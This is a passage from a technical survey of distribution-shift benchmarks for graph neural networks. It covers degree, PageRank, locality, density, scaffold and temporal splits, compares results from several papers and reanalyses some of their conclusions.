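Guo and colleagues tested their twelve methods on degree splits of 13 networks. Over the six networks they highlight, GraphMAE has the smallest average drop, at 6.75 points. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use only the edges, have the largest drops. On DBLP, Node2vec falls from 76.2% to 43.9%, plausibly because a single edge gives little information about a node's position in the network.

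The drop depends heavily on the dataset. These are results for five of the e-commerce networks, in percent and percentage points:

| Network | GraphSAGE: ID | GraphSAGE: OOD | GraphSAGE: drop | DeepWalk: drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookHis | 84.8 | 82.6 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| ElePhoto | 84.8 | 71.5 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| BookChild | 60.9 | 45.5 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| SportsFit | 92.9 | 77.5 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
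| Amazon-Ratings | 41.3 | 44.2 | −2.9 | 1.1 |

GraphSAGE does better on low-degree nodes of Amazon-Ratings than on high-degree ones. Linked products in that network often have different ratings, so additional neighbours may help little.

### Popularity, locality and density

Degree is only one way to describe a node's position. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, by Bazhenov and colleagues, proposes three splits that work on any graph. Each one ranks the nodes by a structural measure and treats half of them as in-distribution (ID) and half as out-of-distribution (OOD). As percentages of all nodes, the ID half provides 30% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. In the OOD half, the 10% ranked nearest the ID nodes are used for validation and the most extreme 40% for testing.

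**Popularity** uses PageRank. Imagine a surfer who follows a random edge at each step with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run:

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)AD^{-1}\pi+\alpha p$$

Here $\pi$ lists the PageRank of every node, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and $p$ gives the probability of landing on each node after a jump, normally $1/n$. Models train on nodes with high PageRank, which simulates labelling the most visited web pages or most cited papers first.

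**Locality** uses *personalised* PageRank, in which the surfer always jumps back to the same node. Bazhenov and colleagues choose the node with the highest PageRank. Nodes near it get high values, so the training set is one compact region of the graph. The split simulates data collection by a crawler that starts from one page and follows links.

A path of three nodes, $a$–$b$–$c$, shows the difference between the two measures, with $\alpha=0.2$:

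| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PageRank | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Personalised PageRank, restarting at $a$ | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

**Density** uses the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that also have an edge between them. For a node with degree $d_i$ and $\gamma_i$ edges among its neighbours, it is

$$c_i=\frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

If a node has four neighbours and two edges among them, its clustering coefficient is $c_i=4/12=1/3$, since two of the six possible pairs have an edge. The coefficient measures density around a single node, whereas the splits of molecules and proteins use the density of the whole graph. Models train on nodes with high coefficients. The OOD half contains nodes with a single neighbour, whose coefficient counts as zero, and also many hubs, because most pairs of a hub's neighbours have no edge between them.

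### Locality is the hardest of the three

These are the drops in accuracy from the ID to the OOD test set under ordinary training. The last column shows how well the model's uncertainty identifies OOD nodes under the density split.

| Dataset | Popularity | Locality | Density | AUROC, density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Computer | 10.01% | 21.95% | 7.91% | 44.24 |
| Amazon Photo | 8.54% | 30.93% | 3.58% | 41.08 |
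| Coauthor CS | 3.13% | 1.22% | 4.86% | 50.91 |
| Coauthor Physics | 3.42% | 4.75% | 1.41% | 37.50 |
| Cora-ML | 3.94% | 14.61% | 17.09% | 81.55 |
| Citeseer | 0.02% | 26.51% | 8.39% | 66.90 |
| Pubmed | 3.23% | 5.71% | 0.78% | 58.60 |
| OGB-Products | 2.86% | 2.83% | 0.12% | 36.00 |
| Average | 4.39% | 13.56% | 5.52% | 52.10 |

The large drops under locality probably come partly from label shift. Linked nodes tend to share a class in all these networks, so the region around one node will have a larger share of some classes, and a smaller share of others, than the whole network.

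Bazhenov and colleagues also conclude that density shift is harder than popularity shift, but this depends on one dataset, Cora-ML. Without it, the average drop is 3.9% for density and 4.5% for popularity.

On Citeseer, the popularity split, which ranks nodes by PageRank, lowers performance by 0.02%, while GRL-Safety's degree split lowers it by 12.3 points for GFT and 17.9 for LLaGA. The models and test shares differ, but PageRank and degree also rank nodes differently. In an undirected graph, PageRank without the random jumps is proportional to degree, but the jumps can change the ranking. For example, two documents that cite only each other have one neighbour each, but both have exactly the average PageRank, $1/n$. A popularity split can therefore rank them well above other documents with a single neighbour.

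Simple methods do well on these splits. Across seven datasets, Mixup has the best average rank of six methods for OOD accuracy under popularity shift (2.1). A deep ensemble, which averages models trained from different random starts, ranks best under locality (2.3) and density (2.0) shifts. Ordinary training has average ranks between 4.0 and 4.1.

### Can a model recognise unfamiliar nodes?

If a model can't classify OOD nodes well, it should at least be less certain about them, so that a person can check its answers. OOD detection tests this. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

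$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

A confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39, and an uncertain one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has 1.09. The score is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random out-of-distribution node has higher entropy than a random in-distribution node.

Entropy works well under popularity shift and locality shift, with average AUROCs of 81.40 and 85.65. Under density shift the average is 52.10, which Bazhenov and colleagues call almost the same as random guessing. They attribute this to the fact that standard GNNs cannot count triangles, which determine the clustering coefficient.

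Although the average doesn't show it, the AUROC is between 36 and 45 on four of the eight datasets, so on those the model is usually *more* confident about OOD nodes than about ID nodes. An inability to detect triangles doesn't explain this, since it should give an AUROC of about 50. A better explanation is that the OOD half contains hubs, and nodes with many neighbours are often easy to classify.

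Greater confidence is a problem only when the model is wrong. On OGB-Products, accuracy falls by only 0.12%, so there is almost no loss to detect. On Cora-ML, accuracy falls by 17%, but the model's uncertainty is a useful warning, with an AUROC of 81.55. Amazon Computer is more worrying because accuracy falls by 7.91% and the AUROC is only 44.24.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty don't reliably help. Under popularity shift, plain entropy has the best average rank (1.4) of six methods. Under locality shift, a deep ensemble that measures uncertainty by the disagreement between its members ranks best (1.1).

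Improving OOD accuracy can also make OOD detection worse. Bazhenov and colleagues changed the architecture so that it processes a node's own features more independently of its neighbours. Under popularity shift, this raised OOD accuracy on five of seven datasets and lowered it on none, but OOD detection got worse on all seven. They see this as evidence of a trade-off, since a model that represents familiar and unfamiliar nodes similarly is less able to tell them apart. Under density shift, however, the same change improved detection on four of seven datasets.

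### Why low-degree nodes are harder

As with the splits by graph size, a low score on low-degree nodes may result from the shift, or these nodes may simply be harder because they carry less information.

Suppose that each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of sharing a document's class. With one neighbour, copying its class is right 80% of the time. With five, at least three share the document's class 94% of the time. Even a perfect user of this evidence would have a gap of 14 points without any distribution shift. (Low-degree nodes are also easier to attack, for a similar reason.)

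As with small molecules, researchers could separate the two effects by training a second model on the low-degree nodes. Let $a(S,T)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on group $S$ and tested on unseen nodes from group $T$, with $H$ for high-degree and $L$ for low-degree nodes. Then

$$a(H,H)-a(H,L)=\underbrace{a(H,H)-a(L,L)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{a(L,L)-a(H,L)}_{\text{shift}}$$

If $a(H,H)=80\%$, $a(L,L)=70\%$ and $a(H,L)=62\%$, 10 points of the 18-point drop would be due to difficulty and 8 to the shift. Both models should train on the same number of nodes. Low-degree nodes might also be worse *training* examples, and a third model trained on a mixture of degrees would help check for this.

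GOOD's random splits allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from the test papers being harder to classify. On arXiv, the ID group makes up 60.5% of the papers. If a model trained on a random sample classifies those papers as well as the ID-trained model does (77.5%), its overall accuracy of 73.0% implies about 66.1% on the rest. The gap is then 11 points without a degree shift, compared with 19 in the shifted test. For Cora, the same calculation gives a gap of 7 points, compared with 16 in the shifted test. In both datasets, the papers outside the ID group include some of middling degree, so the gap for the lowest-degree papers is probably larger. Difficulty may therefore explain half of the drop or more.

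GRL-Safety comes closer to the control in its test of fairness between nodes. Guo and colleagues train the models without a degree-based split, then compare their accuracy on the best-connected and worst-connected fifths of the test nodes. Most methods are more accurate on the well-connected nodes, but the gap varies. On WikiCS, GFT has a gap of 14.6 points, which a shift in degree between training and test can't explain. On ElePhoto, its gap is only 3.6 points, while GraphSAGE loses 13.3 points under the degree split and UniGraph2 loses 15.1. Although these are different methods, the comparison suggests that the shift matters more on ElePhoto.

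Low-degree nodes may also differ from well-connected nodes in ways unrelated to their number of neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, new papers have few citations and may cover newer subjects. Researchers could test for this by deleting edges from well-connected test nodes until each has one neighbour. If accuracy on these nodes stayed well above accuracy on nodes that had one neighbour to begin with, the number of neighbours would not fully explain the lower accuracy on low-degree nodes.

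## Tests on generated graphs

Researchers who generate graphs write the rule that produces the labels, so they can change one property and keep the rule fixed. Sorting real data into splits can't guarantee this. Gui and colleagues point out that researchers can generate graphs of any size or shape, but can only sort real graphs by properties those graphs already have.

### A small pattern in a larger graph

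Each graph in GOOD-Motif, the generated dataset in *GOOD*, joins a base graph, such as a wheel, tree or ladder, to a small pattern, or motif, shaped like a house, cycle or crane. The motif alone determines the label. In the size split, training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes, validation graphs have 20 to 75 and test graphs have 68 to 155. In a second split, training graphs are built on wheels, trees and ladders, and test graphs are built on paths.

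Wang, Chang and Lin report these accuracies for a GIN, in percent, averaged over ten runs:

| Training method | New base graph | Larger graphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| DropEdge (deletes random edges) | 45.1 | 45.6 |
| AIA (alters graphs with learned masks) | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| OODA (adds generated graphs) | 75.3 | 60.8 |

Guessing among three equally common motifs would score 33%. On larger graphs, 13 of the 15 specialised methods tested score within 3 points of ordinary training. OODA scores 9 points higher than ordinary training, but its lead over AIA could be chance, since both methods' scores vary by about 8 points from run to run.

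It is unclear why OODA helps, because the graphs it adds are barely larger than the training graphs. Each step of 0.01 in its exploration setting adds about one node, and the highest setting tried on this split is 0.05. The smallest test graph has 23 more nodes than the largest training graph.

DropEdge probably does badly because it can destroy the motif. The house motif has six edges, so deleting each edge with probability 0.1 leaves it intact only 53% of the time. The graph keeps its label even when the motif is broken.

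The readout in these models averages the states of all nodes, which may explain part of their difficulty with graph size. A five-node motif contributes 25% of the average in a 20-node graph but 5% in a 100-node graph. Summing the states would preserve the motif's contribution, but the base graph's contribution would grow. Either way, the classifier's input changes with graph size even when the motif is the same.

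### When local patterns change with size

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give a more general explanation, based on what a GNN can detect around each node. A node's 0-pattern is its own features. Its 1-pattern adds the collection of its neighbours' features, and its $d$-pattern combines its own $(d-1)$-pattern with those of its neighbours. Two nodes with the same $d$-pattern get the same state from a standard GNN with $d$ layers, however large their graphs are. (A GCN needs patterns one step deeper, because its weights depend on the neighbours' degrees.)

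Suppose every large graph contains at least one node whose pattern never occurs in the small graphs used for training. Yehudai and colleagues prove that for any regression task a $d$-layer GNN can solve, some slightly deeper GNN gets every small graph right and every large graph wrong. Training error can't rule out this deeper GNN, but the theorem does not say that training will produce it.

Whether patterns change with graph size depends on how the graphs grow. The Erdős–Rényi model, the simplest random graph, joins each pair of $n$ nodes independently with probability $p$, which gives a mean degree of $p(n-1)$. If $p$ stays fixed, the mean degree grows with $n$. To keep it at $d$, the generator has to set $p=d/(n-1)$, which falls as $n$ grows.

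| What stays fixed | Nodes | Mean degree | Degree of most nodes | Expected triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| edge probability 0.3 | 50 | 14.7 | 8 to 21 | 529 |
| edge probability 0.3 | 500 | 149.7 | 129 to 170 | 559,130 |
| mean degree 6 | 50 | 6 | 1 to 11 | 36 |
| mean degree 6 | 500 | 6 | 1 to 11 | 36 |

With $p$ fixed at 0.3, almost every node in the larger graph has a new pattern, because no node in a 50-node graph can have more than 49 neighbours. If the mean degree is fixed instead, graphs of the two sizes have almost the same degree distribution, so the small training graphs already contain most of the neighbourhoods found in the large ones.

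### GraphUniverse

Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, introduce a generator that controls mean degree and size separately. It works at three levels:

- The *universe* defines a set of communities. Each has typical node features, a tendency towards high or low degree, and its own rates of linking to the others. These stay the same in every graph.
- A *family* sets ranges for the number of nodes, the mean degree, the homophily and the number of communities per graph.
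- For each *graph*, the generator draws values from these ranges, picks some of the communities and samples the edges.

It joins nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij}=\min\big(1,\ \theta_i\theta_j\,P[c(i),c(j)]\big)$$

where $c(i)$ is the community of node $i$, $\theta_i$ makes some nodes better connected than others, and the matrix $P$ holds a base rate for each pair of communities. The generator rescales $P$ to reach the chosen homophily and mean degree.

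For example, a graph might have two equally large communities, a homophily of 0.8 and a mean degree of 6. Ignoring the $\theta$ factors, the base rate is 9.6% within a community and 2.4% between communities if the graph has 101 nodes, and 1.6% and 0.4% if it has 601. In both cases, the average node has about 4.8 neighbours from its own community and 1.2 from the other.

The main task is to predict each node's community. Van Langendonck and colleagues trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, then tested on new graphs from the same universe, first with 250 to 400 nodes and then with 550 to 700. Accuracy fell by only about 2%, as expected from the theory when neighbourhoods barely change. It fell slightly more for GPS, the hybrid of message passing and attention, and for Neural Sheaf Diffusion (NSD), a generalised form of message passing. Both have components that depend on more of the graph than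 a node's neighbourhood.

### Why a GIN miscounts triangles

The second task is to count the triangles in the whole graph. Only GPS, NSD and the GIN did well on graphs of the sizes used in training, and the GIN's performance collapsed on larger graphs. GPS and NSD kept their performance, but NSD ran out of memory on the largest graphs, so its result covers only graphs with up to 400 nodes.

Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that traditional message-passing models overfit to the sizes they train on. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one model on one task, and the random graphs above suggest that the cause may be more specific. With a mean degree of 6, the 50-node and 500-node graphs each have about 36 triangles, so the average node belongs to 2.2 triangles in the smaller graph but only 0.22 in the larger. Since a standard GNN generally can't detect triangles, it has little information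 to distinguish the nodes in one graph from those in the other.

If the model learns from the small graphs how many triangles usually go with each neighbourhood and adds up these estimates, it would predict 360 triangles for the 500-node graph, ten times too many. GraphUniverse's graphs have communities and more varied degrees, so the numbers would differ, but the GIN could be making the same kind of error. If so, stable neighbourhoods are enough for size generalisation only when they contain the information the task requires.

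### New graphs, new degrees and new homophily

GraphUniverse also lets researchers compare *transductive* tests, where training and test nodes belong to one graph, as in Cora, with *inductive* tests, where the test graphs are new. GIN did very well in the transductive setting and poorly in the inductive one, and NSD did the reverse. H2GCN and ChebNet did especially well on strongly heterophilous single graphs but had no clear advantage on new graphs.

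Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that the GIN memorises the structure of a single graph. However, the transductive setting also has much less training data. Training on 70% of one 1,000-node graph gives 700 labelled nodes, while 700 graphs of 50 to 200 nodes give about 87,500. This difference alone would make models that need more data look worse in the transductive setting.

Van Langendonck and colleagues also shifted other properties by small amounts, such as homophily by 0.1 and mean degree by 4. The effect depended on the training graphs as well as the architecture. Raising homophily could lower accuracy for models trained on graphs with almost no homophily, and raise accuracy for models trained on graphs with a medium level. They call the drop counterintuitive for GraphSAGE, but a plausible explanation is that the model learns from the lack of shared communities. If linked nodes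 almost never share a community in training, the model can learn to rule out a neighbour's community when classifying a node. Higher homophily makes this rule less reliable because it changes the relation between neighbourhood and label, which a change in size at fixed mean degree does not.

### Graph algorithms on larger inputs

Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, test whether models can learn to solve classic graph problems. The models train on a million graphs of 16 nodes, and the standard test graphs have 128. For six of the seven problems, Stoll and colleagues also ran the trained models on graphs of up to 512 nodes, with 1,000 graphs at each size. These are the F1 scores, except for topological sorting, where the measure is the error:

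| Problem | Transformer: 128 nodes | Transformer: 512 nodes | GIN: 128 nodes | GIN: 512 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum spanning tree (cheapest edges that connect all nodes) | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.610 | 0.882 |
| Steiner tree (cheapest edges that connect chosen nodes) | 0.516 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| Bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
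| Maximum clique (largest group with all pairs linked) | 0.488 | 0.493 | 0.350 | 0.267 |
| Maximum matching (most edges without a shared node), 384 nodes instead of 512 | 0.701 | 0.577 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Topological sorting (an order in which every edge points forward), error | 0.135 | 0.207 | 0.149 | 0.218 |

Both models improve on the two tree problems and get worse at topological sorting. Stoll and colleagues say performance also gets worse on cliques and matching, but only the GIN gets worse on cliques and only the transformer gets worse on matching.

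The table covers only graphs 8 to 32 times the size of the training graphs, so it doesn't show any drop in score at smaller sizes. The scores also come from one training run per model. The GIN is unstable on spanning trees, and its 0.610 is well below its average of 0.729 over several runs on 128-node graphs.

The larger test graphs differ from the training graphs in structure as well as size. Training uses only Erdős–Rényi graphs in this experiment, while the test graphs come from six generators in equal shares. Two of the six fix the edge probabilities, so their graphs become better connected as they grow. For Steiner trees, the Erdős–Rényi probability is 0.14, which gives a mean degree of about 2 at 16 nodes, 18 at 128 and 72 at 512. The other four roughly fix the number of edges per node. The Barabási–Albert generator, for example, adds nodes one at a time with two edges each, so the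 mean degree stays close to 4.

Stoll and colleagues acknowledge that these changes in degree and connectivity may explain the improvements. The problems themselves can become easier. In the bridges dataset, the Barabási–Albert graphs gain one edge per new node, so they are trees and every edge is a bridge. The Erdős–Rényi graphs have a mean degree of 56 at 512 nodes, and almost none of their edges are bridges. A model could do well on both kinds of graph by checking whether the graph is sparse.

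### Varying size and density together

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, vary the number of nodes (20, 50 or 100) and the edge probability (0.5 to 1.0) in the same experiment. Each graph is a network of pipes with limited capacities, and each pipe belongs to one of several agents. The model predicts every agent's share of influence over the maximum flow through the network. The underlying measure, the Banzhaf value, is the average change in the maximum flow when the agent joins a group of other agents:

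$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\big[v(C\cup\{j\})-v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $m$ agents, and $v(C)$ is the maximum flow using only the pipes that belong to group $C$. With 20 agents there are over a million groups, so a fast approximation is useful.

Models trained on complete graphs, where $p=1$, transfer to other sizes but not to other densities. In a complete graph, every intermediate node joins the source directly to the sink, so paths of two steps suffice to find the maximum flow. A model trained only on such graphs never has to handle longer paths. When trained on sparser graphs, GINE (a version of GIN that uses edge features) and EdgeConv (which computes its messages from edge features) transfer well to other densities, including complete graphs, but GAT does not.

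Transfer between graph sizes is also asymmetric, since models trained on small graphs do better on large ones than models trained on large graphs do on small ones. Kempinski and Kachman conclude that models learn patterns from small graphs that scale up. This transfer happens even though the mean degree grows with size at every fixed $p$, so new neighbourhoods don't always lead to failure.

The targets may also become easier to predict on larger graphs. The generator assigns pipes to agents at random, so the agents' shares become more equal as the number of pipes grows. With five agents, the number of pipes an agent owns at the source of a complete graph typically varies by 46% around its average with 20 nodes, and by 20% with 100. A model that predicted equal shares would therefore probably have a smaller error on the larger graphs. Comparing the GNNs with this simple rule would show how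 much they had learned.

### Graphs that differ by one or two edges

In *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) label directed graphs by whether they have an exact structural property, such as "every node has exactly one outgoing edge". Their 352 datasets cover 16 such properties, with one property per dataset. Random sampling would almost never produce graphs with some of these properties. For example, only about one in $10^{41}$ directed graphs on 13 nodes is a total order. Che and colleagues therefore use Alloy, a software tool that searches for structures satisfying a logical specification.

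In the GraphRandom datasets, the negative examples are random graphs without the property being tested. In GraphPerturb, each positive graph has a negative counterpart that differs by only one or two edges. These edits change the correct label, so the model's prediction should change too, whereas attack tests usually count a changed prediction as a failure.

Che and colleagues train on small graphs and test on graphs with 1 to 10 more nodes, at most 30 in total. They keep the message-passing layers fixed and compare nine readouts, which they call global pooling methods. They score each readout by accuracy weighted by graph size, so guessing scores 0.5.

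| Training data | Test data | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random | random | high for most properties, often close to 1 |
| close pairs | close pairs | from about 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on the property |
| random | close pairs | often near 0.5, with exceptions up to 0.85 |

A model could get the result in the last row with a shortcut, by roughly counting edges. A 10-node graph in which every node has one outgoing edge has 10 edges, while a random graph that includes each of the 100 possible edges (counting self-loops) with probability one half has about 50. A rough count is enough to tell these apart, and it also works on larger graphs, but it fails when the negative example has 9 or 11 edges.

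After training on close pairs, most readouts do well on properties like this one. The models can therefore represent the rule, but they don't need to learn it to fit random examples. All nine readouts still score about 0.5 on total order and on the *connex* property, which requires an edge between every pair of nodes. Their accuracy on close pairs also falls as the graphs grow.

The choice of readout has a small effect on average. Soft attention, which learns how much weight to give each node, scores 3.5% above the average of the nine methods, and the worst method scores 3.2% below it. A plain mean scores within 0.5% of it. The differences are larger for individual properties, but no readout is best for all of them.

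### Do the results carry over to real graphs?

Van Langendonck and colleagues tested whether models rank similarly on real and generated graphs. They took five real collections of graphs, four of them molecular, and for each one generated graphs with a similar range of sizes, degrees and homophily. In the molecular datasets, the type of atom served as the community. They ranked the same models on the real task and on community detection in the generated graphs. When they excluded the two baselines that don't pass messages, the two rankings correlated positively for all five datasets. With GraphWorld, an earlier generator that they used to produce a single graph per dataset, about half of the correlations were negative.

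This supports using generated graphs to shortlist models, though only seven models remain in the comparison. With so few, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The check also compares rankings on data without a shift, so it doesn't show that a model that loses 2% on larger generated graphs would lose 2% on larger real ones.

The generators also leave out structure that may matter. GraphUniverse can't insert specific triangles, stars or geometric arrangements, and Van Langendonck and colleagues warn that this limit could favour models suited to community structure. Kempinski and Kachman note that Erdős–Rényi graphs may lack the communities and hierarchy of real networks.

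Predicting the effect of a change in graph size from degree alone can mislead. In GOOD's size split of the HIV dataset, models with ordinary training do much worse on the small test molecules, although the number of neighbours per atom hardly depends on size. The middle 90% of molecules in the dataset have a mean degree between 2.0 and 2.5, and the community detection results in GraphUniverse would suggest that a change of size does little harm in this case. The readout may be responsible, as it may be in GOOD-Motif, or small molecules may differ chemically in ways that none of these generators reproduces.

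## Shifts that arise from time and chemistry

Some distribution shifts come from how people collect and use data. Models trained on old papers have to classify new ones, and models for drug discovery often have to assess molecules unlike any tested before. Splitting a dataset by date or chemical structure resembles these situations more closely than sorting it by size or degree, where researchers choose the shift themselves.

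### A scaffold split, step by step

Chemists often develop a drug by keeping a molecule's core and varying the groups attached to it. After a random split, many test molecules have close relatives in the training set, so a model can score well by recognising familiar cores. A scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core together. Diphenhydramine, an antihistamine with 19 atoms other than hydrogen, shows how it works:

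1. Delete the side chains. Diphenhydramine has two six-atom rings joined by one carbon atom, plus a chain of six atoms that leads to no other ring. Without the chain, 13 atoms remain. This is the molecule's Bemis–Murcko scaffold.
2. Put all molecules with the same scaffold in one group.
3. Sort the groups by size. Fill the training set with the largest groups until it holds 80% of the molecules, then fill the validation and test sets with the rest.

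*Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports a dataset of 2,039 molecules with 1,102 scaffolds, 843 of which appear in only one molecule each. The shared scaffolds cover only 1,196 molecules, too few to fill a training set of 1,631. Under the procedure above, every validation and test molecule would therefore have a scaffold found nowhere else in the dataset. The same thing happened in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), where all 3,206 test molecules had unique scaffolds.

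Not all scaffold splits work this way. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) describes a "balanced" version that assigns groups partly at random, and warns that such differences between splits make many published scores incomparable. Molecules without rings have no scaffold, so the usual procedure puts them all in one group. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) treats this group as too varied and divides it further.

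A new scaffold can also be very similar to an old one. Doxylamine, another antihistamine, differs from diphenhydramine by one extra carbon atom and a nitrogen atom in one of the rings. The nitrogen changes the scaffold, so a scaffold split can put one drug in the training set and the other in the test set. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) measures how similar each test molecule is to its closest training molecule, on a scale from 0 to 1. On hERG, one of its datasets, the median similarity is 0.784 after a random split and 0.658 after a scaffold split. The scaffold split lowers the similarity, but many test molecules still have a fairly close match in the training set.

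### A small drop can belong to a bad model

GRL-Safety, by Guo and colleagues, compares random and scaffold splits on two molecular datasets. In one of them, BACE, the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUROC scores for six of the ten methods tested. The last column shows the drop as a fraction of the model's original lead over guessing, which scores 50.

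| Method | Random split | Scaffold split | Drop | Share of lead lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 | 58% |
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 85% |
| GAT | 62.9 | 48.1 | 14.7 | all |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 | 51% |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.5 | 53% |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 | 67% |

OFA is the best of the ten methods on new scaffolds. GCN has a smaller drop than OFA but scores barely above chance there. It started only 14.5 points above chance, which limited how far it could drop. BGRL has the largest drop of all but still ranks third on new scaffolds.

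A small drop is a poor reason to choose a model, although Guo and colleagues single out GraphSAGE as the strongest method on BACE because its drop is the smallest. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between a small drop and a high scaffold score is −0.24 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The score on the random split is a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.77. On Tox21, which covers 12 toxicity tests, UniGraph2 has both the smallest drop (5.4 points) and the lowest scaffold score (70.2).

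BACE has about 1,500 molecules, so a 10% test set has about 150, and a score near 60 has a standard error of roughly 5 points. That error is too small to explain the gap between OFA and GCN, but it could explain the gap between OFA and GIT. The three best methods also had the advantage of pretraining on other collections of molecules, which may have included scaffolds missing from BACE's training set.

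### Do scaffold splits change the ranking?

*WelQrate* (2024), a benchmark for drug discovery, found that more complex graph models did better on random splits, but their advantage tended to disappear on scaffold splits. A simpler baseline using expert-designed chemical descriptors still performed well there. Relying on random splits could therefore lead someone to choose a more complex model that does no better on new chemistry.

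*Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compares strategies for picking promising molecules from the HIV dataset, and their ranking hardly changed. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.964, which means that about 98% of pairs kept their order. However, these strategies use random forests and simple neural networks, so the result is only weak evidence about GNNs.

The size of the drop can also differ between studies of the same data. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) trained a GCN on six molecular datasets, with random and scaffold splits of equal size. AUROC fell on five of them, by as much as 28 points on BBBP, a blood-brain barrier dataset. It did not fall on Tox21, where all ten of Guo and colleagues' methods lost 5 to 8 points. The GCN results come from single runs without tuning, which may explain the disagreement.

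### Old papers and new papers

For their temporal test, Guo and colleagues train on arXiv papers published up to 2010, validate on papers from 2011 to 2016, and test on papers from 2017 onwards. OFA has the smallest drop of the twelve methods, at 9.61 points.

This isn't clear evidence that OFA works best on new papers. All seven pretrained methods, including OFA, had the arXiv network in their pretraining data, so they may have processed the later papers before the test. Guo and colleagues also report only the drops in score for this test, not the scores themselves.

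Temporal splits are rare outside citation networks. One exception is Elliptic, a network of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions that *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) split by time.

### GraphLand

Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *GraphLand*, introduced 14 datasets from industrial applications such as fraud detection and advertising. Ten of them have dates, and for these the benchmark offers three settings:

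- a random split, with 50% of nodes for training and 25% each for validation and testing
- a temporal split in the same proportions, where the earliest nodes are for training
- the same temporal split with later nodes and their edges removed from the graph during training, as when users join a service after its model is finished

The first two settings have equal amounts of training data, unlike many of the comparisons in earlier sections. The table shows GAT's scores and the best model in each setting. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks, average precision for the next two and $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) for the last.

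| Task | Random | Temporal | New nodes unseen | Best model in each setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product category | 79.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 | GT, GT, GT |
| Region of a social network user | 46.7 | 20.4 | 13.4 | GT, GT, GT |
| Topic of a website | 50.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 | GT, GAT, GT |
| Banned crowdworkers | 63.8 | 38.6 | 24.5 | GAT, GCN, LightGBM-NFA |
| Fraudulent websites | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.0 | GraphSAGE, GAT, GraphSAGE |
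| Click rate on adverts | 35.7 | 39.2 | 37.2 | GAT, GAT, GAT |

GT is a graph transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours. LightGBM-NFA is a decision-tree method that also receives summaries of the neighbours' features.

Bazhenov and colleagues stress that the temporal split is much harder than the random split, and the scores support this for every dataset except the one on adverts. The rankings are much more stable than the scores. The model with the best average on the random split is also first on the temporal split for six of the ten datasets. On three of the other four, the new leader's margin is within the variation between runs. When new nodes are unseen during training, the random-split winner stays first on nine of the ten. The four GNNs give 60 pairwise comparisons across the ten datasets, and the temporal split reverses only seven.

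For these datasets, selecting a model on a random split would usually have yielded a good one but badly overstated how well it would work. The exception is the crowdworker data, where scores are erratic. When the new workers are unavailable during training, GAT's standard deviation is 9.6 points and LightGBM-NFA's score rises from 31.8 to 45.5.

### When the share of fraud changes

Some of these drops come partly from label shift. In the crowdworker data, 21.8% of workers are banned in the random test set and 8.6% in the temporal one. The smaller share lowers average precision even if the model detects banned workers as well as before.

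A rough calculation shows how much. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive cases, and let $T$ and $F$ be the shares of positive and negative cases that the model flags. The odds that a flagged case is truly positive are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{F}$$

If $T$ and $F$ stay the same, a precision of 63.8% at the old share becomes about 37% at the new one. GAT's temporal score is 38.6, so the change in the share of banned workers could explain the whole drop. For website fraud, the share falls from 0.66% to 0.15%, which would lower GAT's score from 20.4 to about 5.5. Its actual score is 16.5, so GAT may be better at detecting fraud among the later websites than among the earlier ones. Average precision combines many cut-offs, so these are only estimates.

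The same problem affects regression. On Twitch, a streaming site, a model that always predicts the training average has an $R^2$ of −22.3% on later users. For such a model, $R^2$ is minus the squared difference between the training and test averages, divided by the variance of the test values, so the averages must differ by about 0.47 standard deviations.

### Size, degree and density in natural shifts

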